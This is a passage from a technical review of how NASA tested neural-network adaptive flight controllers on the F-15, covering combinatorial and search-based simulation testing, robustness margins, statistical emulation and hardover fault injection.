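By the same arithmetic, 487 purely random runs would cover about 98 percent of the combinations on average and miss about 400. A random batch would need about 1,600 runs for a 95 percent chance of covering them all. Guaranteeing coverage therefore reduced the number of runs by roughly two thirds.

Each run simulated ten seconds of flight in steps of 0.005 seconds, with one set of simultaneous doublets in pitch, roll and yaw. The team had no requirements document for the model, so it wrote its own definition of failure.

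| Quantity | A run failed if |
|---|---|
| Sideslip | it changed by more than 5° in one step |
| Angle of attack | it changed by more than 30° in one step |
| Altitude | it changed by more than 1,000 ft in one step |
| Roll rate | it exceeded 200°/s |
| Pitch rate | it exceeded 110°/s |
| Yaw rate | it exceeded 30°/s |
| Any output | it became infinite or "not a number" |

Some of these limits are extremely loose. A change of 1,000 feet in 0.005 seconds is a speed of 200,000 feet per second, so that check could detect only a breakdown in the calculation. A controller that made the aircraft oscillate unpleasantly could have passed every check.

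Slightly more than half the runs failed and output NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity. Calculations that use a NaN usually return another, so one NaN can spread through the whole controller.

To find the cause, the team gave the results to TAR3, a rule learner. TAR3 looks for ranges of a few parameters in which an outcome is unusually common. With failures scored as 1 and successes as 0, it ranks a range by

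lift = share of failures within the range / share of failures in all runs

TAR3 could combine up to four parameters, but it found only one that mattered by itself, a roll gain in the PID compensator. The gain's normal value was 0.5, and the team varied it from 0.1 to 0.6. More than 90 percent of runs failed when the gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, a lift of roughly 1.8. Drawing random values within the bins helped because a grid with one fixed value per bin could not have placed the boundary at 0.54.

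The rule did not explain the fault, because failures were still almost as common as successes outside that range, and no value of the gain was safe. Keeping the gain below 0.54 would not have fixed the bug.

The team then repeated the same 487 runs without the neural networks. None produced a NaN, so the problem involved the networks, and the roll gain suggested it was the roll network in particular.

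The team found the rest of the explanation with a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states other software can reach. Their checker, MCP, ran out of memory on the first pass through the full simulation, while the networks were learning. So the team recorded the roll network's inputs and outputs and found a time step at which all the inputs were ordinary numbers but the output was a NaN. They then ran MCP on the roll network's code alone, using those inputs. MCP traced the NaN to an exponential function with no limit on its input. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, an exponential overflows to infinity when its input exceeds about 709. Limiting the input removed the NaNs.

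Thompson and colleagues say that the bug could have been fatal on an aircraft. Half of all runs failed, so ten random runs would have revealed it 99.9 percent of the time, without three-way coverage. The larger batch was more useful for diagnosing the bug than for finding it, because its runs were spread evenly enough for TAR3 to pick out one gain among eleven. The study gives good reason to combine simulation that takes little computing time with a detailed check of one component, but it is weak evidence that 487 runs are enough to find a rare fault.

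It also provides no evidence about damage tolerance. The model allowed engineers to fail any control surface in any position, but none of the eleven parameters represented damage. The runs covered the controller's tuning but left out failures, which engineers do not choose. Adding the 14 Gen 2a cases, including the healthy aircraft, as a twelfth parameter would have nearly doubled the number of three-way combinations, from 20,625 to 39,875. The theoretical minimum would have risen from 125 runs to 350, so a test that included damage would probably have been feasible.

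### How many parameters a real fault involves

Three-way coverage makes sense only if most faults depend on three parameters or fewer. The Ames re-entry study defended this assumption by arguing, plausibly, that the simplest bugs appear when one parameter has a particular value, the next simplest when two do, and more obscure bugs when more do. The study cited three earlier papers for the claim that a small set of tests catches most coding errors, and called the evidence "anecdotal".

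*Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*, by Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to a small gas-powered prototype for a lunar lander. The team used both 1,000 random runs and a three-way design. In the reported results, 258 runs strayed more than 3 metres from position, 167 landed too fast vertically and 49 too fast horizontally, while 656 met all three requirements. TAR3 linked failure to a combination of four parameters: the vehicle's mass, sideways centre of gravity, one of its moments of inertia and initial rotation. The team then restricted the initial orientation and lowered the tank pressure for the first free flight, and the flights succeeded.

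This was a practical success, but a rule with four parameters goes beyond what the team's choice of three-way coverage guarantees. The result suggests that physical systems can have important interactions among more than three parameters. It doesn't refute the method, because TAR3 did not show that all four parameters were necessary.

NIST has broader evidence on how many parameters interact to cause a failure. Its main studies ran from 1999 to 2004 and produced one of the three papers the Ames team cited. NIST's 2008 summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, covered six studies, in which the maximum ranged from four to six parameters, and called the data "certainly not conclusive". In a 2016 bulletin, NIST reported that neither it nor other researchers had found a failure involving more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024,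 still gives six as the practical maximum. One or two parameters cause most failures, but NIST recommends four-way to six-way coverage for strong assurance.

For the eleven gains in the IFCS study, the cost would rise as follows.

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 1,375 | 25 |
| Three-way | 20,625 | 125 |
| Four-way | 206,250 | 625 |
| Five-way | 1,443,750 | 3,125 |
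| Six-way | 7,218,750 | 15,625 |

Actual designs need more runs than the minimum. If a six-way design exceeded the minimum by the same factor as the team's three-way design, it would need about 61,000 runs, which would take one computer a week at normal speed. By NIST's standard, three-way coverage was a modest choice for a safety-critical controller, and the team could feasibly have used stronger coverage.

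Applying the NIST evidence to a neural flight controller also requires extrapolation, because the evidence comes largely from conventional software such as databases, browsers and medical devices. In *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) limit their claim that combinatorial testing can equal exhaustive testing to variables with a small set of discrete values. Gains, speeds and angles are continuous, and a bin counts as covered after a single draw. Suppose a fault appears only when each of three gains falls within a particular tenth of its bin. The 487 runs would cover that combination of bins about four times, with a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the fault each time. Despite full three-way coverage, the tests would miss the fault more than 99 percent of the time.

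Learning adds another difficulty because a fault can depend on a series of manoeuvres. If a weight becomes dangerous only after ten similar manoeuvres in a row, and each manoeuvre counts as a parameter, the fault involves ten parameters. Tests with six-way coverage might miss it, and the NIST studies provide no evidence that such faults are rare in controllers that learn.

### More runs or longer runs

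A fixed amount of computing time allows many short runs or fewer long ones. The 487 runs simulated about 81 minutes of flight in total, about as much as eight ten-minute runs. Short runs work well for a fault like the unguarded exponential, which appeared within ten seconds, but much less well for slow learning. On the Gen 2a test card, four yaw weights were still growing when each test ended, and a ten-second run would have shown only the start of that growth.

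Butler and Finelli's formula assumes that the probability of failure stays constant. In a footnote, they write that if it changes during a flight, the tester has to put the system into a random state for each point in the flight and test it from there. This applies to an online-learning network because its weights are part of its state.

Starting weights for the short runs are better taken from simulated long flights than drawn at random, since many random sets of Gen 2's 23 weights could never arise from flying. The tester can simulate long flights with different manoeuvres and failures, save the weights at intervals, and start the short runs from those saved sets. The starting weights then become another parameter in a random or three-way design. The number of long flights still limits the claim that the results can support. If 3,000 short runs start from weights learned on only 30 flights,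 and the failures depend mainly on what the network has learned, the evidence is again closer to 30 tests than to 3,000.

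## Searching for failures and predicting untested runs

A grid, a random batch and a three-way design all fix the list of runs before the first one starts, so if the aircraft nearly loses control in one run, the team can't use that result to choose the next. Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, and statistical models use them to predict the results of untested runs.

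In *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*, Belcastro explains that aircraft damage, unusual attitudes and bad weather can combine in too many ways to test them all, and that most loss-of-control accidents involve a combination. Belcastro argues that tests must therefore expose a system's weaknesses and locate the boundary between safe and unsafe operation, rather than only show that the system works in a few selected conditions.

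### Two NASA search tools

Jacklin and colleagues describe two search tools that NASA had for learning controllers by 2005. The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test tool (ANCT), then in development, works on a Simulink model. An engineer enters each parameter's minimum, maximum and step size, along with the requirements for success. ANCT can run every combination of parameter values, add random numbers to the inputs for Monte Carlo testing, or search the ranges with a genetic algorithm.

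After each run, a scoring function that the engineer supplies examines the outputs over a chosen part of the flight and returns a number for how badly they broke the requirements. ANCT also records a pass or fail for each output, but the number is more useful to a search because it shows how close a passing run came to failing. For example, if the roll-rate limit is 200 degrees per second and the score is the peak rate divided by the limit, runs that peak at 60 and 190 both pass, but they score 0.30 and 0.95. The search can then try more settings like those of the second run.

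A genetic algorithm does this with a group of runs at a time. It might start with 40 random sets of gains, keep the ten that gave the worst flights, and make new sets by mixing values from pairs of them. It then changes a few values at random to avoid retesting the same settings, and repeats the process. After several rounds, most runs lie in regions where the controller does badly.

The score determines which failures such a search can find. In the IFCS model with the unguarded exponential, the roll rate might have looked ordinary until just before the overflow, so a score based on roll rate might have done little to guide the search towards the fault. A score based on the size of the exponential's input would have guided it there, but the engineer would have had to suspect the exponential already to choose that score.

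The second tool, Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation (RASCLE), connects to an existing nonlinear simulation and looks for unstable regions in as few runs as possible. Jacklin credits it to NASA's Langley Research Center. RASCLE follows a gradient, the direction of parameter change that reduces stability fastest.

Suppose that raising the learning gain by 1 percent lowers the damping of an oscillation by 0.004, and raising the time delay by 1 percent lowers it by 0.003. The damping then falls fastest when the percentage increases in gain and delay are in the ratio 4 to 3. The search takes a step in that direction, measures the slopes again and repeats until the damping reaches zero. A simple way to measure the slopes is to make one run at the current settings and one more for each parameter, with only that parameter slightly changed. For the eleven gains in the IFCS study, each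 step would take 12 runs, so the study's 487 runs would have been enough for 40 steps.

Following a gradient works well if stability declines smoothly towards a single weak region. If there are several weak regions, the search may stop at a mild one and miss a worse one, so engineers usually restart it from different points. The search also needs a numerical measure of stability, which is hard to define when the controller is learning. Jacklin points out that the usual gain and phase margins, which measure how much extra gain or lag a control loop can tolerate, do not apply to a controller whose gains keep changing. Engineers can calculate them in simulation one moment at a time, but a good margin at one moment is little evidence that the controller will be stable a few seconds later, when its weights may have changed.

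The published evidence for both tools is thin. Jacklin and colleagues cite a 2005 conference paper by Soares, Loparo and colleagues on verifying adaptive networks with ANCT, but do not report how many failures the tool found. For RASCLE, they cite a 2002 design specification and user's guide and a 2003 paper on validation methods. Jacklin's 2008 account describes RASCLE in almost the same words and adds no test results. The designs are sensible, but neither account shows that the tools found failures that the same number of random runs would have missed.

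### Measuring the distance to the nearest failure

A search can also produce a safety margin. In *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy start from the nominal parameters, the engineers' best estimate of the real values. They draw a region around this point, wider for less certain parameters, and enlarge it proportionally until some point in it fails a requirement. The margin is the size of the region when this happens.

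For a rectangular region, let p̄ᵢ be the nominal value of parameter i and mᵢ the distance from there to the edge of the original region. The method finds the smallest scaling factor α for which some failing set of parameters satisfies

|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ α mᵢ for every i

If α is greater than 1, the controller meets its requirements everywhere in the original region. If α is less than 1, the controller fails somewhere in that region. Crespo and colleagues give the margin a negative sign if the controller fails even at the nominal values.

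A two-parameter example shows how this works. Suppose a controller opposes an aircraft's pitch rate q, but acts on a measurement that is T seconds old:

dq/dt = −a q(t − T)

Here a combines the controller's gain with the strength of the control surfaces. For this equation, oscillations die out only if aT is less than π/2, or about 1.571. Let the nominal values be a = 10 per second and T = 0.05 seconds, so aT is 0.5. The engineers think each value could be off by up to half, so the edges of the ranges are 5 per second and 0.025 seconds from the nominal values.

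| What varies | a at failure | T at failure | Scaling factor α |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 31.4 | 0.050 s | 4.28 |
| T alone | 10 | 0.157 s | 4.28 |
| Both | 17.7 | 0.089 s | 1.54 |

Varying one parameter at a time makes the controller look almost three times as robust as it is. The true margin is 1.54, which the search finds at the corner where both parameters are high.

Random runs could easily miss that corner. If the team enlarged the region slightly too far, to α = 1.6, about one random draw in 1,700 would fail, and a batch of 1,000 random runs would miss every failure 55 percent of the time. An optimisation program would move directly towards the corner because it looks for the nearest failing point.

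The margin depends on the shape of the original region. If the engineers trusted the delay to within 25 percent, α would rise to 2.11 even though the controller was the same. Margins are therefore useful for comparing controllers only if the engineers use the same region for each one.

Crespo and colleagues tried the method on eleven published controllers for a standard problem, two masses joined by a spring. Six quantities were uncertain, including the masses, the spring stiffness and a delay. Each controller had to be stable, settle within 15 seconds and keep its commands within a limit. Only three met all the requirements at the nominal values.

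The best of the three had an overall margin of 0.038. In the paper's units, the nearest failure was within a region in which each mass varied by only about 2 percent. The same controller's margin for stability alone was 0.437, more than ten times as large, so an engineer who checked only stability would have badly overestimated its robustness. The traditional gain margin was also a poor guide to robustness. A controller with a gain margin of 6.0 decibels could tolerate larger changes in the parameters before becoming unstable than one with a gain margin of 15.1 decibels.

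The method can also put an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the region contains no failures, the failure probability is at most the chance that the real parameters lie outside it. In the two-parameter example, suppose a and T are independent and normally distributed, and the original region extends two standard deviations each way. The enlarged region then extends about 3.09 standard deviations each way, and the parameters have a 0.4 percent chance of lying outside it. The true failure probability is much lower, because most points outside the region are also safe. To estimate it, the team needs to simulate only the random draws that fall outside the region. By the paper's formula, 100 such runs give about the same accuracy as 25,000 ordinary Monte Carlo runs.

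This saving depends on finding the nearest failure. Crespo and colleagues warn that the optimiser may find a more distant one instead, in which case the region contains failures and the margin is too large. They suggest testing some points within the region and restarting the search from any that fail.

Crespo and Jacklin also disagree about how to use the probability of failure. Crespo and colleagues would sometimes accept a simple controller with a small chance of failure, because removing the last few failures can require a much more complicated one. Jacklin replies that flight safety requires stability in the corner cases too. Jacklin's position suits an airliner's normal controls, but a small chance of failure may be acceptable in a system that operates only after rare damage.

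Related work extends the method in two directions. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, use the margins to adjust controllers as well as judge them. Crespo, Kenny and colleagues, in *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*, bound the set of flight conditions from which a control strategy can safely return an aircraft to level flight. For a damaged aircraft, such a boundary could be more informative to a pilot than a margin on gains.

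The original method assumes that the uncertain parameters stay constant during a run. It can use the output of a nonlinear simulation, so a team could apply it to a learning controller, but the margin would hold only for the manoeuvres simulated.

### Predicting the Gen 2 simulator's runs

If a simulation is slow, a team can fit a statistical model to the runs already done and use it to predict the rest. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (He, Lee and Davies, 2012) did this for an early prototype of the Gen 2 simulator. Of the 967 runs, 569 became unstable and ended early, and the other 398 completed all 1,901 steps of 0.01 seconds.

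The runs varied the stick and pedal gains, a damping coefficient, several controller gains and the networks' learning rates. None of these parameters represented damage. Every run started at the same speed and altitude and used the same pilot input, a full doublet in pitch, roll and yaw at once, one second each way. The study therefore predicts how the controller's tuning affects one manoeuvre in one flight condition.

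He and colleagues used a treed Gaussian process. A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar results. It measures the similarity of two settings with a correlation, which in its simplest form is

c = exp(−r d²)

where d is the distance between the settings and r controls how quickly the similarity fades. A prediction starts from the average result and moves towards the known results, by an amount that depends on c.

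Suppose failing runs last 250 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 50 steps, and one run with a gain of 0.50 lasted 150 steps. Let r be 100. Given only that run, the model makes the following predictions.

| Gain | Correlation with the known run | Predicted steps to failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.78 | 172 | 31 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 213 | 46 |

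The prediction is certain at 0.50 because the simulator always gives the same output for the same inputs. Farther away, the prediction moves back toward the average and its uncertainty grows. He and colleagues prefer this method to an ordinary neural network because they think a network usually understates its possible error between tested points.

The method has trouble with sudden changes. If a controller works at a gain of 0.53 and fails at 0.55, a single smooth model will blur the boundary. The tree solves this by dividing the settings into regions, for example at a gain of 0.54, and fitting a separate Gaussian process in each. The program chooses the divisions from the data. To predict success or failure, it uses a model of this kind to score each outcome, then converts the scores to probabilities.

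Each division uses only one parameter, which suits a boundary like "gain above 0.54". The boundary in the earlier example, aT = π/2, is a curve in both parameters, so the tree would have to approximate it with a staircase of small regions, each of which would need its own runs.

He and colleagues trained the model on 867 runs and tested it on the other 100, chosen at random.

| Actual result | Predicted failure | Predicted success | Total |
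|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Success | 8 | 30 | 38 |

The model was wrong on 11 of 100 runs, while always predicting failure would have been wrong on 38. It missed 3 of the 62 failures, or 4.8 percent. With only 62 failures to test on, the long-run miss rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 13.5 percent.

For safety, the column of predicted successes matters most. Of the 33 runs that the model predicted would succeed, 3 failed, or one in 11. The predictions are accurate enough for choosing which runs to make next, but far too inaccurate to replace those runs. A team that wanted to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 could not count predicted successes as runs without a failure.

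He and colleagues also divided the failures into three groups by how long the run lasted. The paper gives two error rates for predicting whether a run would succeed or fall into one of these groups. One table shows 27 errors in 100 predictions, including 8 successes mistaken for failures, while the text reports 21 errors, including 2 such successes. Another table also gives 8, so 27 percent is probably right. Many of these errors may have confused one kind of failure with another, which matters less than mistaking a failure for a success.

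The late failures are more worrying. Of the 569 failures, 498 occurred within 280 steps, or 2.8 seconds. Only 71 came later, and the model misclassified all five of those in the test set. He and colleagues say this result should be disregarded because the model had so few late failures to learn from. That explains the errors, but late failures are the most likely to involve slow learning, so it would have been better to make more runs like them than to set them aside.

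The model could also predict when a run would fail. A single model for all the runs was off by an average of 369 steps. When He and colleagues trained a model on failures alone, the average error fell to 34 steps, about a third of a second, but they measured this only on runs that had failed. In practice, the program must first classify each run as a success or a failure, and it predicts 1,901 steps for any failure it misclassifies as a success. If the three missed failures had ended near step 200, the average error for the 62 failures would have been about 115 steps.

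The model also predicted whole curves, such as the aircraft's rotation over time. It described each curve as a sum of 25 standard waves and predicted the size of each wave. The paper calls these predictions highly accurate, but its main evidence is a set of sample curves for one output.

He and colleagues had not yet used the model to choose new runs. They planned to use it to locate the boundary between success and failure and to pick the tests that would reduce the model's uncertainty fastest. Near the boundary, where the model predicts about a 50 percent chance of failure, a run would be informative whether it succeeded or failed. A run with a predicted 1 percent chance of failure would usually just confirm the prediction.

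NASA had already applied similar statistics to the neural network itself. Gupta and colleagues describe the Confidence Tool, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates a range for the network's output while it learns. In an F-15 simulation at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the range was narrow until a canard failed, then widened sharply and narrowed again as the network learned.

A narrow range means that the network has settled, though possibly on a poor solution. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its neighbours. The width of the range would still be a good score for a search, which could look for failures and manoeuvres after which the range stays wide.

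### Searching over manoeuvres and disturbances

Holding the pilot's input fixed leaves out a major source of failures in a controller that learns. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) searched for the worst pilot inputs and the worst aircraft parameters at the same time, using a nonlinear simulation of a modern high-performance aircraft. Their results showed that a search for bad stick movements can give too favourable a result if it ignores uncertainty in the aircraft model. The same approach would suit Gen 2, whose weights depend on earlier manoeuvres, although every extra stick movement adds quantities to search.

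The worst input may also be one that no pilot would ever make. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, deals with this by looking for the most likely way to fail. A simulator normally draws its gusts and sensor errors at random. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses them step by step, with a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely choice. It tries to find the failing sequence with the largest value of

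log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability, or the probability density, of the disturbance at step t.

For example, suppose gusts are independent and normally distributed. A gust of z standard deviations lowers the total by z²/2 compared with calm air, so one gust of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, while four gusts of 1.5 lower it by 4.5 altogether. If both sequences make the aircraft lose control, the search would return the four moderate gusts first, because they are about 33 times as likely (e^3.5 ≈ 33). This is attractive for testing controllers that learn online, where several ordinary disturbances in a row could produce a bad set of weights that no single gust would.

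The failures that the search finds depend on the probabilities in the simulator. Engineers have good data on gusts, but much less on how a pilot moves the stick in a damaged aircraft. If the pilot model makes rapid stick reversals too unlikely, the search will avoid the inputs that lead to pilot-induced oscillation.

### When a search finds nothing

A failure that a search finds is solid evidence, because the team can repeat the run and examine it. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the controller may be sound or the search may have used a poor score, stopped too early or explored the wrong parameters.

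Let s be the probability that the search would find a serious fault if there were one. Suppose the team thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance of such a fault. After a search that finds nothing, the chance becomes

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

The chance falls to 9 percent if s is 0.9, but only to 41 percent if s is 0.3, even if both searches took the same number of runs. The team can learn little from the number of runs unless it also knows how good the search is at finding faults.

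The F-15 studies give little help with estimating s for rare faults, because the runs by He and colleagues and by Thompson and colleagues failed so often that almost any method would have found a failure. Thompson and colleagues accept that simulation-based testing relies on rules of thumb and cannot guarantee safety.

Runs chosen by a search cannot count towards the zero-failure bound, which requires random draws. The share of these runs that fail also does not estimate the failure rate in service, because the search targets conditions where failures are likely. A team can use both kinds of run by searching first, repairing what it finds, and then testing the repaired controller on a new batch of random runs.

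A search can only find violations of requirements that someone has written down. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues make this central to their research agenda for drones, self-driving vehicles and other machines that rely on large AI models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They argue that varied inputs and neuron coverage provide limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. They propose generating tests from formal requirements, then using the failures to refine those requirements and the mathematical checks based on them. AI models could suggest requirements and scenarios, but other tools would have to check the suggestions wherever possible. They report no test results from a flight controller.

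The most direct way to estimate s is to plant faults in known locations, run the search without giving it those locations, and count how many faults it finds. If it finds 18 of 20, s is about 0.9 for faults of that kind. This estimate may be much too high for other kinds, especially faults that develop only after minutes of learning.

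## Injecting faults into the controller itself

A stabilator lock or a canard multiplier tests whether a neural controller can help a damaged aircraft. But the controller can also fail. Its software may calculate a wrong command, its computer may stop, or its data link may corrupt a good command on the way to the flight computer. Engineers test for these faults by feeding false commands or broken signals into the system. The rest of the system should then disconnect the controller before it does harm, whereas after a stabilator lock the controller should stay on and correct for the damage.

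### Telling damage from a faulty controller

*Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) lists nine kinds of abnormal situation that should make the F-15 leave its research mode. Some concern the aircraft, such as a failed sensor or engine, or flight outside the permitted limits. Others concern the controller: a fault that the research computer reports, a failed data bus, or excessive activity in the networks.

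Excessive activity is the hardest of these to judge because a large, sudden command may be the right response to damage. In one simulation, the team locked the right stabilator 4 degrees from trim, and a simplified monitor flagged excessive roll error 0.16 seconds later, although the network had no fault. This monitor's settings were chosen only for illustration, and the team's fuller design temporarily loosened the limits after each injected failure.

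The team first considered 36 signals for the monitor, half based on tracking errors and half on the networks. None proved redundant in simulation. One surface failure showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, and another showed up in the sum but not in the output. The team still cut the list to six signals, three tracking errors and three network outputs, partly to make the monitor easier to validate. A monitor with more signals could have detected some problems sooner.

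### Failure modes and effects testing

In failure modes and effects testing, engineers list how parts of a system could fail, predict the response to each failure, then cause the failure and compare the result with the prediction. *The Hyper-X Flight Systems Validation Program* (Redifer, Lin and colleagues, 2007) describes how NASA did this for the X-43A, a small uncrewed aircraft built to fly at up to ten times the speed of sound. The team took its list from an earlier written analysis of possible failures, then matched the aircraft's functions with the phases of the mission, because the same fault can have different effects before and after launch.

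One test interrupted the loading of a configuration file. The flight computer should have rejected the incomplete file, but it could still mark the file as valid because the last record of the previous file remained in memory. The team changed its procedure so that operators erased the old file before loading a new one. Another test cut one of two data channels, and the second did not take over automatically. Faults like these lie in the connections between parts, so testing each part separately can easily miss them.

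The X-43A team did not run the traditional hardware version of these tests, because the aircraft had no backup for its main parts. The team could tell without a test that an actuator failure would probably cause a loss of control.

The F-15's research computer had no backup either, but a flight control computer with four redundant channels could take over with conventional control laws. The aircraft could therefore survive the loss of the network if the takeover came soon enough. Larson and colleagues report that the formal tests of Gen 2a included failure modes and effects testing, along with piloted runs in which the team inserted system faults.

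### Why a hardover was the worst case

A hardover is an erroneous command that drives a control surface quickly to an extreme and holds it there. Burken and Larson state the assumption behind the F-15 tests: "Single string signals may go hard over any time." A single-string system has only one copy of the equipment. Two research computers would have let the flight computer compare their outputs and disconnect them when they disagreed. The F-15 had only one, so a wrong command could look like a strong correction for damage.

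Burken and Larson note that a second computer would have changed the testing task. The team would still have needed fault injection, because two computers running the same flawed software can issue the same wrong command. The team had also tried to use mathematical stability methods in its verification, but the results were inconclusive. Its safety case therefore depended on limiting what the research computer could command, whatever caused the error.

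In this arrangement, a computer stopping is less dangerous than a hardover, which adds a large false command that can overload the structure within moments. Stopping causes only the disconnection jolt described earlier.

### A hardover every half second

The Gen 2a team tested hardovers in batch runs that included a model of the structural loads. Larson and colleagues name three manoeuvres: a full 360-degree roll with half stick, a tightening turn to 4 g, and a reversal of roll direction at 3 g. For each one, the procedure was as follows:

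1. Start the manoeuvre and insert a hardover at a chosen moment.
2. Let the safety monitor respond, and record the loads as the aircraft returns to its conventional control laws.
3. Repeat the manoeuvre with the hardover half a second later, and continue until the hardovers have covered the whole manoeuvre.

A 20-second manoeuvre therefore took 40 runs. Timing matters because the same false command does more damage when the aircraft is turning hard than when it is flying level.

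Flying three 20-second manoeuvres with the healthy aircraft and with each of the 13 failures on the published list would take 1,680 runs for one flight condition, one network setting and one kind of hardover. Testing hardovers in both directions in roll, pitch and yaw would raise the total to 10,080 runs, which would take only a little over two days on one computer running in real time.

Half a second is still a long time in some manoeuvres. If a full roll takes five seconds, the aircraft turns 36 degrees between one injection time and the next, and a hardover between those times could produce the greatest load. A team could check this with little extra computation by injecting the fault at intervals of a tenth of a second around the worst case.

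A condition failed if any predicted load exceeded 80 percent of the design limit load, and the team would fly it only if further analysis cleared it. The remaining 20 percent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller. Earlier flights suggest this allowance was about right, with little to spare. Gen 2 had a 70 percent limit on predicted loads, yet Bomben and colleagues report a few aileron loads of up to 84 percent. If a prediction of 80 percent were too low by the same proportion, the real load would be 96 percent.

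Such an error was also less dangerous in the ailerons. Their structure was stronger than the actuators that moved them, so an overloaded aileron would yield to the airflow before it broke, a protection the stabilators lacked.

For any disconnection, the pilot's limits were changes of 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically from steady flight, and they applied even when the structure could withstand more.

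### What the hardovers revealed

Larson and colleagues found that the research system's fixed flight limits did not protect against a hardover. In one simulated run, a false nose-up command triggered a disconnection at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not trip. The team judged both responses unacceptable.

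The team then built a monitor that acted on the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. This floating limiter keeps a moving window around the command. The command can change at any rate within the window, but the window itself moves slowly. A command that keeps going in one direction reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge too long (a tenth of a second in pitch), the limiter disconnects the network.

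With the new limiter, the pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g, which is 1.3 g above level flight and within the pilot's limit. Larson and colleagues also report results for two damaged aircraft, each flying level when the hardover began.

| Injected failure | Floating limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Forward fuselage load, as share of design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
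| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator locked at trim | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Left stabilator locked at trim | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

Much of the improvement comes from the limiter's settings. The network's pitch command is an angular acceleration, with a fixed outer limit of 300 degrees per second squared and a window setting of 52. If the window extended that far on each side, as in Napolitano and colleagues' design, a hardover with the stabilator locked at trim could add 52 at once and about 9 more in the tenth of a second before disconnection, so the false command would reach about a fifth of the outer limit.

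These tests led to a design change, which is the best evidence that they were useful. Ordinary runs would not have exposed the weakness of the fixed limits, because a working network would seldom issue such extreme commands.

### Limits of the hardover test

The team tuned the limiter in the same simulator they used to test it, and to the same acceleration and load limits they used to judge the results. The limiter therefore passed partly because of this tuning. Testing hardovers in manoeuvres that the team had not used for tuning would have been a more independent check.

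The limiter also used information that would not be available in a real accident. Its window moved at different speeds depending on the type and size of the failure, and its settings changed over three seconds after the failure began. The type and size were known because the pilot had selected the failure from a menu. Collision damage would not be identified in advance, so the limiter would need settings that worked for any failure, and these might stop a hardover later or block more of the corrections the pilot needed. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that the F-15 experiment was safe than that the same limiter would be safe on an airliner.

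A fault can also be dangerous without being a hardover. A false command that oscillates can stay inside the window, where the limiter allows it to move at full speed. It might load the structure less than a hardover but still provoke the pilot-induced oscillation that Gen 2 was prone to. A tester could use the same half-second method to inject false oscillations of different sizes and frequencies.

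Fault injection also doesn't measure how often a monitor disconnects a healthy network. According to Burken and Larson, the floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times during the project. In the Gen 2 tests, Bomben and colleagues found no nuisance disconnections during normal flying but a few during aggressive flying. A pilot recovering from real damage may well fly aggressively, so losing the network then could be serious.

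A later NASA project relied less on the limiter. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes adaptive controllers on an F-18 with two research computers instead of one. The team kept a floating limiter but also restricted the tests to speeds and altitudes at which, by its analysis, even a full hardover would not exceed the aircraft's load limits. This is a stronger safety argument because the structure stays safe even if the limiter fails, but it restricts testing to a smaller range of flight conditions.

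### Rerunning failed conditions with recorded pilots

If a condition failed the 80 percent rule and further analysis suggested that the scripted stick movements were partly responsible, the team reran it with inputs recorded from a human pilot. If the loads then stayed within 80 percent, the team flew the condition.

A script moves the stick the same way whatever the aircraft does. If reduced stability makes the nose rise faster than intended, the script keeps pulling, whereas a pilot would ease off. The resulting load may then come from a manoeuvre that no pilot would fly.

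However, the rule gave a second test, with recorded inputs, only to conditions that failed with the script. A condition that passed did not also have to pass with recorded inputs, even though some pilots might have flown it more roughly than the script did.

A recording can also contain a genuine reaction to at most one hardover, even when the team inserts the fault at 40 different moments. A real pilot might reduce the load by opposing the false command, or increase it by overcorrecting.

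The choice of pilot also matters. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised with the injected failures, because practice could affect the results. Pavlock and colleagues concluded that studies of adaptive controllers need pilots with a wide range of techniques, and they used five pilots in their adaptive tests. If 30 percent of pilots would exceed the load limit in a certain manoeuvre, a recording of one pilot would pass 70 percent of the time, while recordings of five different pilots would all pass only 17 percent of the time.

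The exception was reasonable for clearing a particular flight by a pilot who had practised it. It gives weaker support to a general claim that a network fault cannot overload the aircraft, because the clearance then depends on the pilot flying much like the recording. Running several pilots' recordings through every condition, including those that had passed with the script, would have largely answered this objection.

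### Checking the model against the hardware

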